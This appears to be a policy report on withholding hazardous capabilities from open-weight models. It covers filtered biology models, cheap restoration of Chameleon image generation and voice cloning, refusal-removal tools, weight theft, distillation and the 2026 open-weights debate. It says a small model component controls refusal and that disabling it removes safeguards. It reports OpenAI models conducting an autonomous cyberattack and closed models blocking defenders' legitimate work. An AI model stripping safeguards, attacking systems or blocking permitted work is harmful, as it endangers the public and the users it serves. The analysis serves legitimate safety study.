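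Fine-tuning restored some ability in both studies, but neither can measure what share of the lost ability came back, because nobody has trained an unfiltered Evo 2. If such a model would have scored 0.17 on Wei and colleagues' test of mutations, fine-tuning undid nearly all of the filter's effect, but if it would have scored 0.5, fine-tuning undid less than a third. ESM-2 is a poor substitute for an unfiltered Evo 2 because it is a different kind of model and fairly weak on viruses.

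### Predicting sequences and causing harm

These tests all measure how well a model predicts viral sequences or the effects of mutations, and nobody has established how a change in those scores relates to a change in danger. Maiwald and colleagues say their results concern whether filtering removes capability, not whether any of the models could help someone cause harm. Spending $80 to make a filtered model match an unfiltered one restores its ability to make these predictions, but turning predictions into a working pathogen would take laboratory work that none of these studies examined.

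The proxies could also make a model look safer than it is. Black and colleagues point out that someone with harmful aims can put up with many failures, whereas a company developing a treatment cannot. A model that is poor on average but occasionally produces something new and viable might therefore be more dangerous than one with better average scores. They call for tests that could rule out particular harms, which a low average score cannot do. Neither of the Evo 2 studies tested what a retrained model could design.

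Scientists who study viruses routinely fine-tune models on viral data. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the companies BioNTech and InstaDeep fine-tuned an earlier ESM model to detect dangerous new variants. EvolutionaryScale reports that the fine-tuned model flagged all 16 variants of concern before the World Health Organization designated them. A team that wanted to do the same with ESM3-open would first have to train it on the missing viral data, which is the kind of training the filter's designers hoped to discourage.

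## What did users do when image and speech models were released incomplete?

Image and speech models have far more users than Evo 2, and developers have released some of them with a function missing. Most of the people who tried to restore the missing function wanted to use it, whereas the teams that retrained Evo 2 on viruses were testing a safeguard. The attempts on image and speech models are the best available evidence of who tries to restore withheld functions outside a controlled experiment, and how far they get.

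### Chameleon, published without image generation

Meta built Chameleon to read and produce any mixture of text and pictures. The model represents both as sequences of tokens, so a single network can predict both. In June 2024 Meta published versions with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters under a research-only licence. These versions could read pictures but produce only text. Meta (2024) said that "risks remain" and that it was withholding image generation for the time being.

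The next month, *ANOLE* (Chern, Su and colleagues, 2024) presented a copy of the smaller model that could generate images. The team had retrained less than 1% of its parameters on 5,859 images, which took about half an hour on eight high-end chips. The computing would cost about $16 at the hourly rate of $4 per chip that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, not counting the work of finding the right part to retrain. When the team trained the whole network in the same way, it produced only striped images.

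Image generation was this easy to restore because the published model could still do most of what drawing requires. ICLR Blogposts' *Fine-Tuning Token-Based Large Multimodal Models*, a later account by the Anole team, reports that one part of the final layer held abnormal values, as if someone had added noise to it, while the rest of the network seemed to work normally. The team then repeated the training with only four photographs of faces, after which the model could draw camels, wine glasses, dogs and valleys. It can't have learned what a camel looks like from four faces, so the release must have suppressed image generation without removing the underlying knowledge from the weights.

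The restored model was usable but flawed. When the team asked for a picture of a city at night with pedestrians on the pavements, the result had no pedestrians. Training the same small part on 30,000 images brought no noticeable improvement, and adding another 100,000 helped only a little. The team concluded that this kind of training could bring out abilities the model already had but could add hardly any new ones. They judged quality mainly by looking at examples, so it isn't clear how close Anole came to the complete model that Meta kept.

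Chern and colleagues also warned that they had done nothing to make the generated images safe. Meta had safety-trained the published models only for text output. A restored capability can therefore reach the public with fewer safeguards than the developer would have put on an official release.

At least one other team also restored image generation, using about 4,600 images, according to Align-Anything's *Chameleon Plus Fine-Tuning Pipeline*. Other researchers have built on Anole. *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025), for example, used it to study models that generate images as part of their reasoning. But Anole doesn't seem to have been widely used. The download page for one version, GAIR's *Anole-7b*, at one point showed 11 downloads in the previous month.

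### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its filtered training data

Stable Diffusion is an image generator that people can download and run themselves. Stability AI released the first version in 2022 and version 2.0 that November. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company used an automatic filter to remove sexually explicit pictures from version 2.0's training data. Because the training data was filtered, as with Evo 2 and ESM3-open, the model had no hidden ability that users could switch back on.

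The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave child abuse images as the reason. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes his message: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model." He was presumably worried that a model that had learned to draw both could combine them, even if its training data contained no abuse images. His solution was to remove the NSFW images, which also took away a lawful use for adults.

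Some users accused the company of censorship and of restricting artistic freedom. Naming an artist also no longer produced pictures in that artist's style, and some users suspected that Stability AI had deleted those artists' work. Mostaque denied this. He said that the component that interpreted prompts in the earlier version, which came from OpenAI, had learned from far more artists and celebrities than the new one in version 2.0. Users could not easily tell whether the company had removed an ability deliberately or lost it as a side effect of another change.

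The filter also wrongly classified many ordinary pictures of people as explicit, which "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). Users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. Within weeks, the company responded to complaints by loosening the filter, fine-tuning version 2.0 on the new selection and publishing the result as version 2.1, which produced better anatomy and hands. The looser filter still excluded adult content, as Stability AI intended.

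Mostaque expected that users could undo that removal. He told critics that they could fine-tune explicit content back in, and that adding something to a model is much easier than taking it out. Users could also keep using version 1, which they already had.

The most ambitious attempt to go further was Unstable Diffusion, a project to train an unrestricted model on 75 million images. Its organisers promised sexual images, but also better human anatomy and fairer treatment of gay and transgender people and different races. In December 2022 they raised over $56,000 from 867 backers on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, Game World Observer reports. Critics objected that the model would threaten artists' careers and could produce pornography of real people without their consent. Kickstarter suspended the campaign, and 80 Level reports that the backers were to get their money back. The group later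 raised about $26,000 directly, less than half the Kickstarter total, according to the software company PromptLayer.

This project needed tens of thousands of dollars from strangers, so Kickstarter could obstruct it. Anole needed $16, so nobody could obstruct it that way. A high recovery cost may therefore protect a release in two ways. It deters some people, and it forces others to raise money in public, where a company or a government can refuse them. The second protection doesn't apply to a group with its own funds.

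### Speech models without a voice encoder

A text-to-speech model reads text aloud, and many recent ones can imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of recorded speech. Without the encoder that turns the recording into numbers, users can still generate speech, but only in voices for which the developer has supplied the numbers. At least three developers have released speech models without the encoder.

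ByteDance published its speech model MegaTTS 3 in March 2025 and said it was withholding the encoder "for security issues". Users could send in a recording of under 24 seconds and receive the numbers representing that voice, which let the company check each request. Some people wanted the encoder itself. One of them, twpc, argued in *Request for Full Release of MegaTTS3* that withholding it went against open-source principles, limited what others could study and kept the community from finding weaknesses.

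Another user supplied an unofficial encoder that works with the published model, so users did not need ByteDance's agreement. *MegaTTS 3 Voice Cloning*, a public demonstration built on the encoder, calls the result "by no means the best voice cloning solution" but says it works well for some purposes. The cost of producing the encoder does not seem to be public.

The French company Mistral released Voxtral TTS in 2026 with 20 preset voices. The public version lacks the encoder needed to imitate a recording, so anyone who tries gets an error message, according to vLLM's *Voxtral 4B TTS 2603*, a guide to running the model. Mistral's motive may have been partly commercial, since it also sells access to the model and allows only non-commercial use of the public copy. An outside author has since published a workaround, according to a summary on daily.dev, but it hasn't clearly become standard.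 For example, *Voxtral-4B-TTS-2603*, a version that volunteers converted to run on ordinary computers, offers only the preset voices.

The third case is a speech model with 1.6 billion parameters, released in July 2025 by Kyutai, a research laboratory in Paris. Kyutai (2025) withheld the part that captures a voice "to prevent abuse", and instead supplied hundreds of ready-made voices and invited people to donate their own. It had considered hidden watermarks to identify generated speech, but explains on the model's page that users of an open model can easily turn these off.

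Nobody appears to have published a replacement for Kyutai's missing part. The job may be hard, but a lack of interest seems at least as likely an explanation, because people who want to clone a voice have other options. Kyutai itself released one in January 2026, a much smaller model called Pocket TTS that runs on the user's own computer and can clone a voice from any recording, according to Kyutai's *Text-to-speech*. Users have to accept terms that forbid cloning people without their consent, but the laboratory has no technical means of enforcing them.

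In all three speech models, the published part can still generate speech in whatever voice the numbers describe. Someone who wants to restore cloning needs a new way to produce those numbers, but doesn't have to train the model to generate speech. Withholding the encoder is therefore a weaker form of removal than it looks, although it did stop users who weren't willing to look for or build a substitute.

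### People who remove refusals

Volunteers are much more active in removing refusals. Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 such models on Hugging Face in July 2026, which is evidence that many people are willing to modify a model and share the result. The number of skilled restorers could be much smaller, because a single uploader can post many versions and free tools now automate most of the process.

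One such tool is Heretic, by Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who calls safety training "censorship". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the same findings, cites Weidmann as saying that removing refusals merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that security professionals can use these models to investigate flaws, but calls Hugging Face's collection "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He thinks determined criminals could remove the refusals themselves, but that mass distribution means nobody else has to.

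Some of the uploads are openly meant for attacks. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same uploader's other models, including another version of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed to break into systems, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that, and the company did not explain to Stokel-Walker how it distinguishes the two.

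Removing refusals is easier than restoring knowledge, mainly because nothing has to be added. Andrew Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a small part of a model can determine whether it refuses a request. Disabling that part makes the model answer questions on every subject at once, so the person doing it doesn't need to understand those subjects or collect text about them. Success is also easy to check, because the model either answers or declines.

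The main difference between removing refusals and recovery training is that a volunteer can write one tool that removes refusals from hundreds of models, whereas recovery training needs a new collection of text for each subject and a new training run for each model. Computing is a smaller difference, since recovery training can also need little of it.

Arditi says he feels "a bit torn" about where this work has led. He would like researchers to look for ways to let users customise a model without removing nearly all its safeguards. A stripped release might offer something similar. Users could remove every refusal and still not get the withheld knowledge, so the developer would have less reason to object to them removing refusals.

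### How far this carries over to biology

Training on four photographs of faces restored Chameleon's ability to draw everything else. The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* showed no such recovery after training on unrelated text, so Chameleon is a poor guide to what would happen if a developer released a language model that had never seen virology papers. The $16 restoration is a better guide to unlearning, which also leaves the knowledge in the weights. A developer who calls a capability "removed" should be able to show that training on a few examples, like the four faces, does not restore it.

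Stable Diffusion 2.0 is a closer match because its developer filtered its training data. But anyone who wants to teach an image model to draw naked people can find millions of pictures. Virus sequences are also easy to find, though practical laboratory knowledge is harder to collect.

Demand would also be smaller, since many people want to make pictures or clone voices but few need a model that can troubleshoot work with viruses. Those who do are mostly scientists, who could retrain a private copy for their own research and would have little reason to publish it. I would not rely on this heavily, though, because users like twpc objected to a missing part on principle, and someone who thinks of safety training as censorship may feel the same about missing virology. Smaller demand should mean fewer attempts, but a single published success would be enough to make the withheld capability available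 to others.

Low use of the restored models is only partly reassuring. People had little reason to choose Anole or the repaired MegaTTS 3 when other free models could generate images or clone voices. If a stripped release were the most capable open-weight model, a restored copy might have no comparable free alternative.

The biggest difference may be how easily users can check whether restoration has worked. Anyone can see that a picture of a street has no pedestrians, or hear that a cloned voice sounds wrong. Volunteers can then try again, and other users can tell them which version is best. A model badly retrained on virology may give fluent but false advice, as Rathi and Radford's filtered models did about medicine, and a hobbyist couldn't tell. Researchers can check protein models fairly easily by comparing predictions with published laboratory measurements, but checking practical advice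 takes an expert or an experiment.

A volunteer could therefore in good faith upload a "restored" virology model that is wrong about the details that matter. Someone planning an attack would have to find the errors in the laboratory, unless they already had the expertise to judge the answers, in which case they would need the model less.

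## Could the withheld part leak?

Someone who obtains the withheld part of a model doesn't need to train the model to recover its hazardous capabilities. Modular training puts that part in a file that already works with the core anyone can download. Data filtering should leave no such part to steal.

A developer who filters training data may still create a dangerous model worth stealing. The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* includes models made by malicious fine-tuning in its list of those that AI companies keep for internal use. OpenAI used this kind of fine-tuning to test gpt-oss. A careful developer of a filtered model would run the same test before release, and so would make a dangerous version of the model. The developer can delete that version after the test, whereas a developer who uses modules usually wants to keep them.

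### How big a module is

Each module in Roland and colleagues' 800-million-parameter model had 49.2 million parameters. At the common two bytes per parameter, a module is a file of about 98 megabytes. The table applies the same proportion to a core with a trillion parameters. It also includes the smaller proportion from the half-labelled test, in which each module was an eighth of the usual size. These file sizes are calculated from the parameter counts and don't come from Roland and colleagues.

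| Core | Size of the core | One module, usual proportion | One module, smaller proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million parameters | 1.6 GB | 98 MB | 12 MB |
| 1 trillion parameters | 2,000 GB | 123 GB | 15 GB |

The bottom row assumes that modules grow in proportion to the core. They may not need to, since the same virology papers are available to train a model of any size. Nobody has trained a module for a model as large as the one in that row, so 123 GB is only a rough estimate.

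Some defences against theft depend on file size. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold a model's weights. Because the weights are so large, copying them out under these limits takes a long time, which gives the company a chance to notice and stop the theft.

Publishing the core weakens this defence. Suppose a developer sets the limit so that copying out a trillion-parameter core and its virology module would take a year. If the core is already public, a thief needs only the module, which is about a seventeenth of the total and would take about three weeks to copy. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) recommend the same kind of limit in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting models against the most capable states. They note that the limit relies on the protected model being much larger than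 the outputs that have to leave, and that developers need other controls if it isn't.

A developer could set a tighter limit for the module. A service for a few vetted laboratories might produce 10 million tokens a day, or about 40 MB of text. At that rate, copying out 123 GB would take more than eight years, but the 98 MB module would take less than three days. So the limit works for a large module on a service with few users, but much less well for a small module or a busy service.

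The hazardous documents may be easier to copy than the module. The 150 million tokens of text that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning would take up about 600 MB, at roughly four bytes per token. A thief would still have to train a model on the documents, but the developer has already found and sorted them, so they need protection too.

### Whether a stolen module would still fit

Roland and colleagues showed that a module works when it is switched back on in the model it was trained with. But instruction tuning would probably have changed the core before it was published. If the developer did that tuning after deleting the module, the module would have been trained with a slightly different core, and nobody has shown whether it would still work in the published one.

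I expect a leaked module would often work with a fine-tuned model, at least roughly, because fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining and usually changes the weights much less. Many developers also publish the model as it was before instruction tuning, and a thief could use that version instead. If the module worked badly, a short round of training might fix it, since the module would already contain the knowledge.

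A developer could try to make stolen modules useless by changing the core substantially before release and keeping the original private. The developer would then have to store the full private model, and a thief would have to steal all of it to get a working model, so limits on outgoing data would be effective again. But before relying on this, the developer would need to measure how much training it takes to make the module fit the public core.

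LoRA adapters raise the same problem, because an adapter is also a small file made to fit a particular model. The developer could instead teach virology to a private copy of a filtered model by updating all of its weights. This creates no small separate file, although someone who stole the private model could compute the difference between its weights and the public ones.

### Theft by outsiders and insiders

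In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic says they never reached its source code or model weights, and that it shut off their access the same day. It also says Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before giving up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

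The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. If Anthropic's account is right, that is some evidence that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its ordinary business systems. However, internal messages could help a more determined intruder learn who works with the weights and where Anthropic stores them.

Much of the work on protecting weights uses a framework by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, which the American research institute RAND published in 2024. It lists 38 distinct kinds of attack and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. A developer at level 3 can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable states, and level 5 is meant to withstand their top-priority operations. *Closing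 the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at about level 3.

RAND's framework has led to more detailed plans for level 5. Thiergart and colleagues are part of a non-profit task force, founded in March 2025, that wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan defences against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

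For now, a state that badly wanted a virology module could probably steal one, but it would need the module less than other thieves would, since a capable state has its own virologists and can train its own models. A small group without that expertise would gain more but is less likely to get past level 3 security. It would be worse if a thief published the module, because everyone else could then combine it with the core they already have.

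Employees could leak the withheld part without having to break in. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights, which makes it harder for one employee to take them. But its policy for the security standard it adopted in 2025 covered only basic insider risk and excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*. Thiergart and colleagues want much stricter vetting and monitoring of staff, and doubt that private companies can do enough of it without government help.

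Publishing the core could leave fewer insiders with access to anything secret. Most researchers could work on the public core, and only the few who study virology or run the vetted service would need the module. Some companies would first have to change how they store weights. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, the leader of the task force says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops.

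### Customers with a copy or an account

Two well-known leaks of model weights happened after developers had shared them with selected outsiders. In one of them, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted them on the message board 4chan, and anyone could download them.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu also appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The leaked copy was a compressed version of an old model that Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. It still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes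 an unexpected powerhouse*.

Mistral had also watermarked the copy. A watermark can help a developer identify the source of a leak and might make customers more careful, but it can't undo the leak. The person responsible for the Miqu leak doesn't seem to have intended harm. A vetting process that looks for malicious customers could easily approve someone who is careless or believes that models should be public.

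Keeping the weights on the developer's servers avoids this kind of leak, but outsiders may still get to use the model. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, partly through someone who worked for an Anthropic contractor. The security officer David Lindner thought this was bound to happen (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Anthropic had restricted the model to a few dozen companies, but he estimated that thousands of people at those companies probably had access.

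Reports describe unauthorised use of Anthropic's Mythos model, not theft of its weights. Anthropic found no evidence that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems, according to Davies (2026), in *Hackers breach Anthropic's 'too dangerous to release' Mythos AI model, report*. Unauthorised use is much better for a developer than stolen weights, because the developer can close an account but can't delete copied weights. But unauthorised use still takes time to notice. The group had reportedly been using Mythos regularly for about two weeks and still had access when the story came out.

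### Copying a module through its answers

A customer can also copy some of a hosted model's knowledge and abilities without access to its weights, by training another model on its outputs. This is called distillation, and AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic says they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

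The distillation campaigns mostly targeted programming, reasoning and tool use, and Anthropic doesn't mention virology. But a distiller can change targets quickly. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Amodei wrote that distillation could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

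Distilling a virology module would be easier than copying a whole model, because the published core already provides the general ability. At 500 tokens each, 300,000 answers would contain as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning. That number of answers is about 2% of the number of exchanges Anthropic reported. No experiment has tested whether model answers would restore a withheld subject as well as scientific papers do. The answers might work better because they are already in the form of advice, or worse because they contain the model's mistakes.

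A developer can protect the withheld part from distillation better than it can protect a general chatbot. Anthropic had to find suspicious accounts among ordinary customers, and one network it uncovered ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A virology service might have only a few hundred customers, all with verified identities. If one of them asked thousands of questions a day across the whole field, the developer should notice. The developer can also keep classifiers running to block answers to the most dangerous questions, even for vetted customers.

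Any hosted model that answers virology questions could serve as the teacher for distillation, including a competitor's, so the problem isn't limited to developers who use modules. Distillation could also happen by accident. If a developer generated training data with the virology module switched on and used it for the next public core, some of the withheld knowledge could end up in that core. To avoid this, the developer would have to track which configuration produced each piece of data.

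### Where to keep the full version

The developer can run the full version as a hosted service for approved users. OpenAI does something similar in cybersecurity, where its Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted defenders more permissive models. No user receives the weights, and the developer can watch for misuse and end access at any time. However, the developer has to pay for vetting, monitoring and secure computers, possibly for a small number of users. Users also have to send their questions to the developer, which a laboratory with confidential research may not want to do.

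GRAM could reduce the cost by letting a developer serve ordinary and vetted customers from the same machines. But this would put the module on far more computers and make it harder to limit outgoing data. Keeping the module on separate machines would be safer, though Roland and colleagues point out that separate deployments are inefficient when some of the models have few users.

Even separate machines couldn't meet the draft level 5 standard if customers reached them over the internet, because the standard prohibits all outside connections to the protected network. Customers would have to visit a secure site, or the developer would have to accept a lower level of security.

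Alternatively, the developer could give copies of the module to trusted laboratories, which could run it on their own computers and keep their research private. This is the hardest arrangement to protect. A single leak from any laboratory would be enough to make the module public, as happened with Miqu. If each of 30 laboratories independently had a 2% chance of a leak each year, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 45%. The 2% is only an illustration, but the total risk rises quickly with the number of copies, and a university department is unlikely to match the security of a large AI company.

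Specialised hardware might eventually let a laboratory use a module without being able to copy it. Thiergart and colleagues describe chips that would decrypt the weights only inside the processor and hide them from the rest of the computer. Today's commercial chips have some of these features, but their makers don't design them to resist someone with physical access, which a laboratory's staff would have.

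The developer could also destroy the module so that nobody could steal it. But vaccine researchers would lose a useful tool, and the developer would lose the main reason for using modules instead of filtering. The developer would also have to find and delete any backups and all the copies of the whole model that were saved at intervals during training. Outsiders could not easily confirm that no copy remained.

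The methods for building the withheld module could also leak. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the 2024 framework to the know-how behind AI systems, which is spread across code, documents and people's memories. Someone can pass on part of it in a short conversation. Tangermann mentions an arrest in October 2026 over the alleged bugging of an executive conference room at OpenAI. A recording device could pick up a discussion of how to build a 123 GB module, even though it couldn't copy the module itself.

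Still, a developer who destroys the module but keeps the documents can train a LoRA adapter to replace it. If adapters work as well in larger models as they did at 800 million parameters, a developer with no approved customers yet could destroy the module before publishing the core and train an adapter later if a vaccine laboratory needed one. Until then, the developer would have to protect the documents, but there would be no finished module to steal.

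## What do advocates of open weights say?

In July 2026 a Chinese model set off a public dispute in the United States over open weights. Beijing-based Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would publish the weights on 27 July. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). It also placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader text ranking and cost roughly 40% less. But Moonshot said that Kimi K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", according to Lawfare.

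Four days after the announcement, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that the US government might restrict such models. Officials had considered several measures the year before. One would have put Chinese AI companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, barring Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Another would have made American companies that host Chinese models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared slowing innovation had blocked all of these measures, but some of those officials had since left.

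Notebookcheck reports that by late July the government had made no decision, and the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, was defending open models. According to an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as such. Officials were worried about Chinese models, most of which happen to be open-weight.

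### The letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, to discourage any restrictions. The version Nvidia (2026) posted had 25 signatories, including Hugging Face, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Mozilla. OpenAI and Google signed later, and by 2 August there were 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Anthropic did not sign.

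The letter, which Microsoft coordinated, argues that open weights increase competition among AI developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud computing and applications. It also says customers can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. The signatories think openness can make AI safer because many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. Outsiders may not notice when a closed model fails. The signatories also argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so the people protecting computer networks need similarly capable models.

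Amodei replied three days later in the statement Anthropic published. He agreed with much of the letter's argument about access, competition and customer control, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also said he had never wanted a ban. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but would do nothing about criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

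He rejected the claims about safety. In his view, open weights may well make safeguards harder to develop, and broad access may help attackers more than defenders. He gave the example of biology, where he thought attackers could have a large advantage. He wanted governments to require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and mentioned modular training as one method that might make open models safer.

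Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls Amodei's position ambiguous. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he points out that the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year. If that happens, Amodei's praise for harmless open models would apply only to weak models, unless developers can remove the dangerous capabilities from strong ones. But hacking is among the hardest capabilities to separate from general ability.

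### Advocates who would remove capabilities before release

Judd Rosenblatt, AE Studio's chief executive, is the most forceful advocate of releasing open weights with the hazardous parts removed. His *Wall Street Journal* article, "How to Beat China and Make AI Safe", puts GRAM at the centre of a national strategy. According to AE Studio's summary, he calls refusals "safety theater" and wants American developers to publish an open-weight model that is better than China's free models, with its dangerous capabilities removed first.

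Releasing a model openly without its hazardous knowledge could attract ordinary users, who would get the best free model and rarely need the missing virology. But someone who wanted help with a pathogen would still prefer a weaker Chinese model that had the knowledge. The strategy therefore helps more with competition against China than with preventing misuse, unless Chinese developers withhold the same knowledge.

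In a press release, AE Studio (2026) calls the present choice "all-or-nothing" because a developer must publish a model with its dangerous knowledge or not publish it at all. Releasing the model without that knowledge would be another option, and developers might then publish stronger models than they do now. They would still have a commercial reason to withhold those models, because competitors could use the published versions for free.

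Rosenblatt says in the same press release that the model "behaved as if it never learned that information", even when simulated attackers tried to restore it. GRAM roughly matched filtering, so the claim is fair as a comparison between the two. But the simulated attackers restored part of the missing information even with very little text. AE Studio's researchers led the work, so the company has an interest in the method's success.

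EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, makes a more cautious case. It publishes open models and signed the July letter. In a blog post about the experiments, O'Brien and colleagues complain that researchers keep adapting safeguards designed for hosted models, even though users of an open model can undo them, sometimes by accident. They want safety methods that suit the needs and philosophy of people who build open models, and think removing hazardous training data should come first. They don't expect filtering to withstand unlimited training on good data, but hope it will stop people who have little data.

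EleutherAI also wants developers to say what they filter. OpenAI reported filtering hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss with a filter reused from GPT-4o. But according to O'Brien and colleagues, no company that reports such filtering has described its method, how much it removed or exactly how the filtering changed the model's abilities. Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, that companies like to claim their datasets are too large for anyone to know what is in them. She said the claim had long angered her, and that "having this out in public enables more people to do better".

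Developers can't always safely disclose everything their filters remove. EleutherAI could discuss its data freely because it had filtered a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A company that listed the most dangerous documents it had removed would show attackers which ones to look for. It could still publish the subjects, the amount of text removed and the test results.

Several companies that signed the letter have withheld something from an open release. Besides OpenAI's filtering, Reflection AI left collections of exploits out of Beam's training data, Meta withheld Chameleon's image generation, and Mistral withheld Voxtral's voice encoder. The letter doesn't discuss the practice, but these companies evidently don't think supporting open weights obliges them to publish everything.

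Nvidia's and Hugging Face's views on stripped releases have to be inferred from their chief executives' more general statements. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wants the United States to develop more open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the industry needs competition rather than consolidation in the interview *Hugging Face’s CEO on Open Source AI, Model Routing* (Delangue, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). Stripped releases are compatible with both positions.

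Releasing models openly with the hazardous parts withheld would probably suit Nvidia and Hugging Face too. Artzi relies on open models as an academic, but points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* what the two companies gain from them. Nvidia benefits when many organisations train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips, while Hugging Face's business is a platform for sharing models. People who download a model without virology knowledge still need chips and a place to download it from.

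### What defenders would lose

The best example for the letter's argument about defence came from Hugging Face itself. On 16 July the company announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack, and days later OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models against the intrusion, but safety protections repeatedly blocked them, according to the Washington Examiner's *The ‘dangerous’ AI models are the ones saving us*. The staff turned to an open model to analyse the attack.

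This example favours open weights in general, but its implications for a stripped release depend on what the developer removes. The closed models failed because their filters reacted to the subject of the questions. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can turn such filters off, and a model without virology knowledge could have analysed the attack just as well. A model without cybersecurity knowledge might have been useless. The objection that defenders lose their tools is therefore much stronger when the developer withholds cybersecurity knowledge than when it withholds virology. The letter mentions only cybersecurity in its argument about defence.

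Defenders could still use the withheld capability through a model hosted on the developer's servers. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, starting with defenders, so that they can repair their systems before a model becomes public. It compares this to telling a software company about a flaw privately before announcing it. Vetted defenders could also fine-tune the hosted model for their own work. Thinking Machines admits that each stage also increases the number of people who could misuse the model.

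Defenders who rely on a hosted model can lose it suddenly. In 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic said that it could comply in time only by disabling access for all customers. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of Mozilla, objected that locking down powerful models doesn't make people safer and only demonstrates who is in control. He was writing about closed models, but a government could cut off a hosted cybersecurity module in the same way. A hospital that had downloaded the core would then lack the part it needed during an attack.

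The developer could avoid this by giving trusted defenders their own copies of the module, but any of them could leak it. Neither arrangement fully replaces an open model that can do cybersecurity work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, doubts that complete open-weight models are as dangerous as critics say. According to a summary, 4o4-ai's *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering*, he argues that having a model's weights isn't enough to produce its full real-world effect, which also depends on computing power and tools. If he is right, developers have less reason to withhold anything. His argument is most convincing for hacking, where an attacker may need to run many agents for a long time, and less convincing for laboratory advice, which takes far less computing power.

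### What researchers would lose

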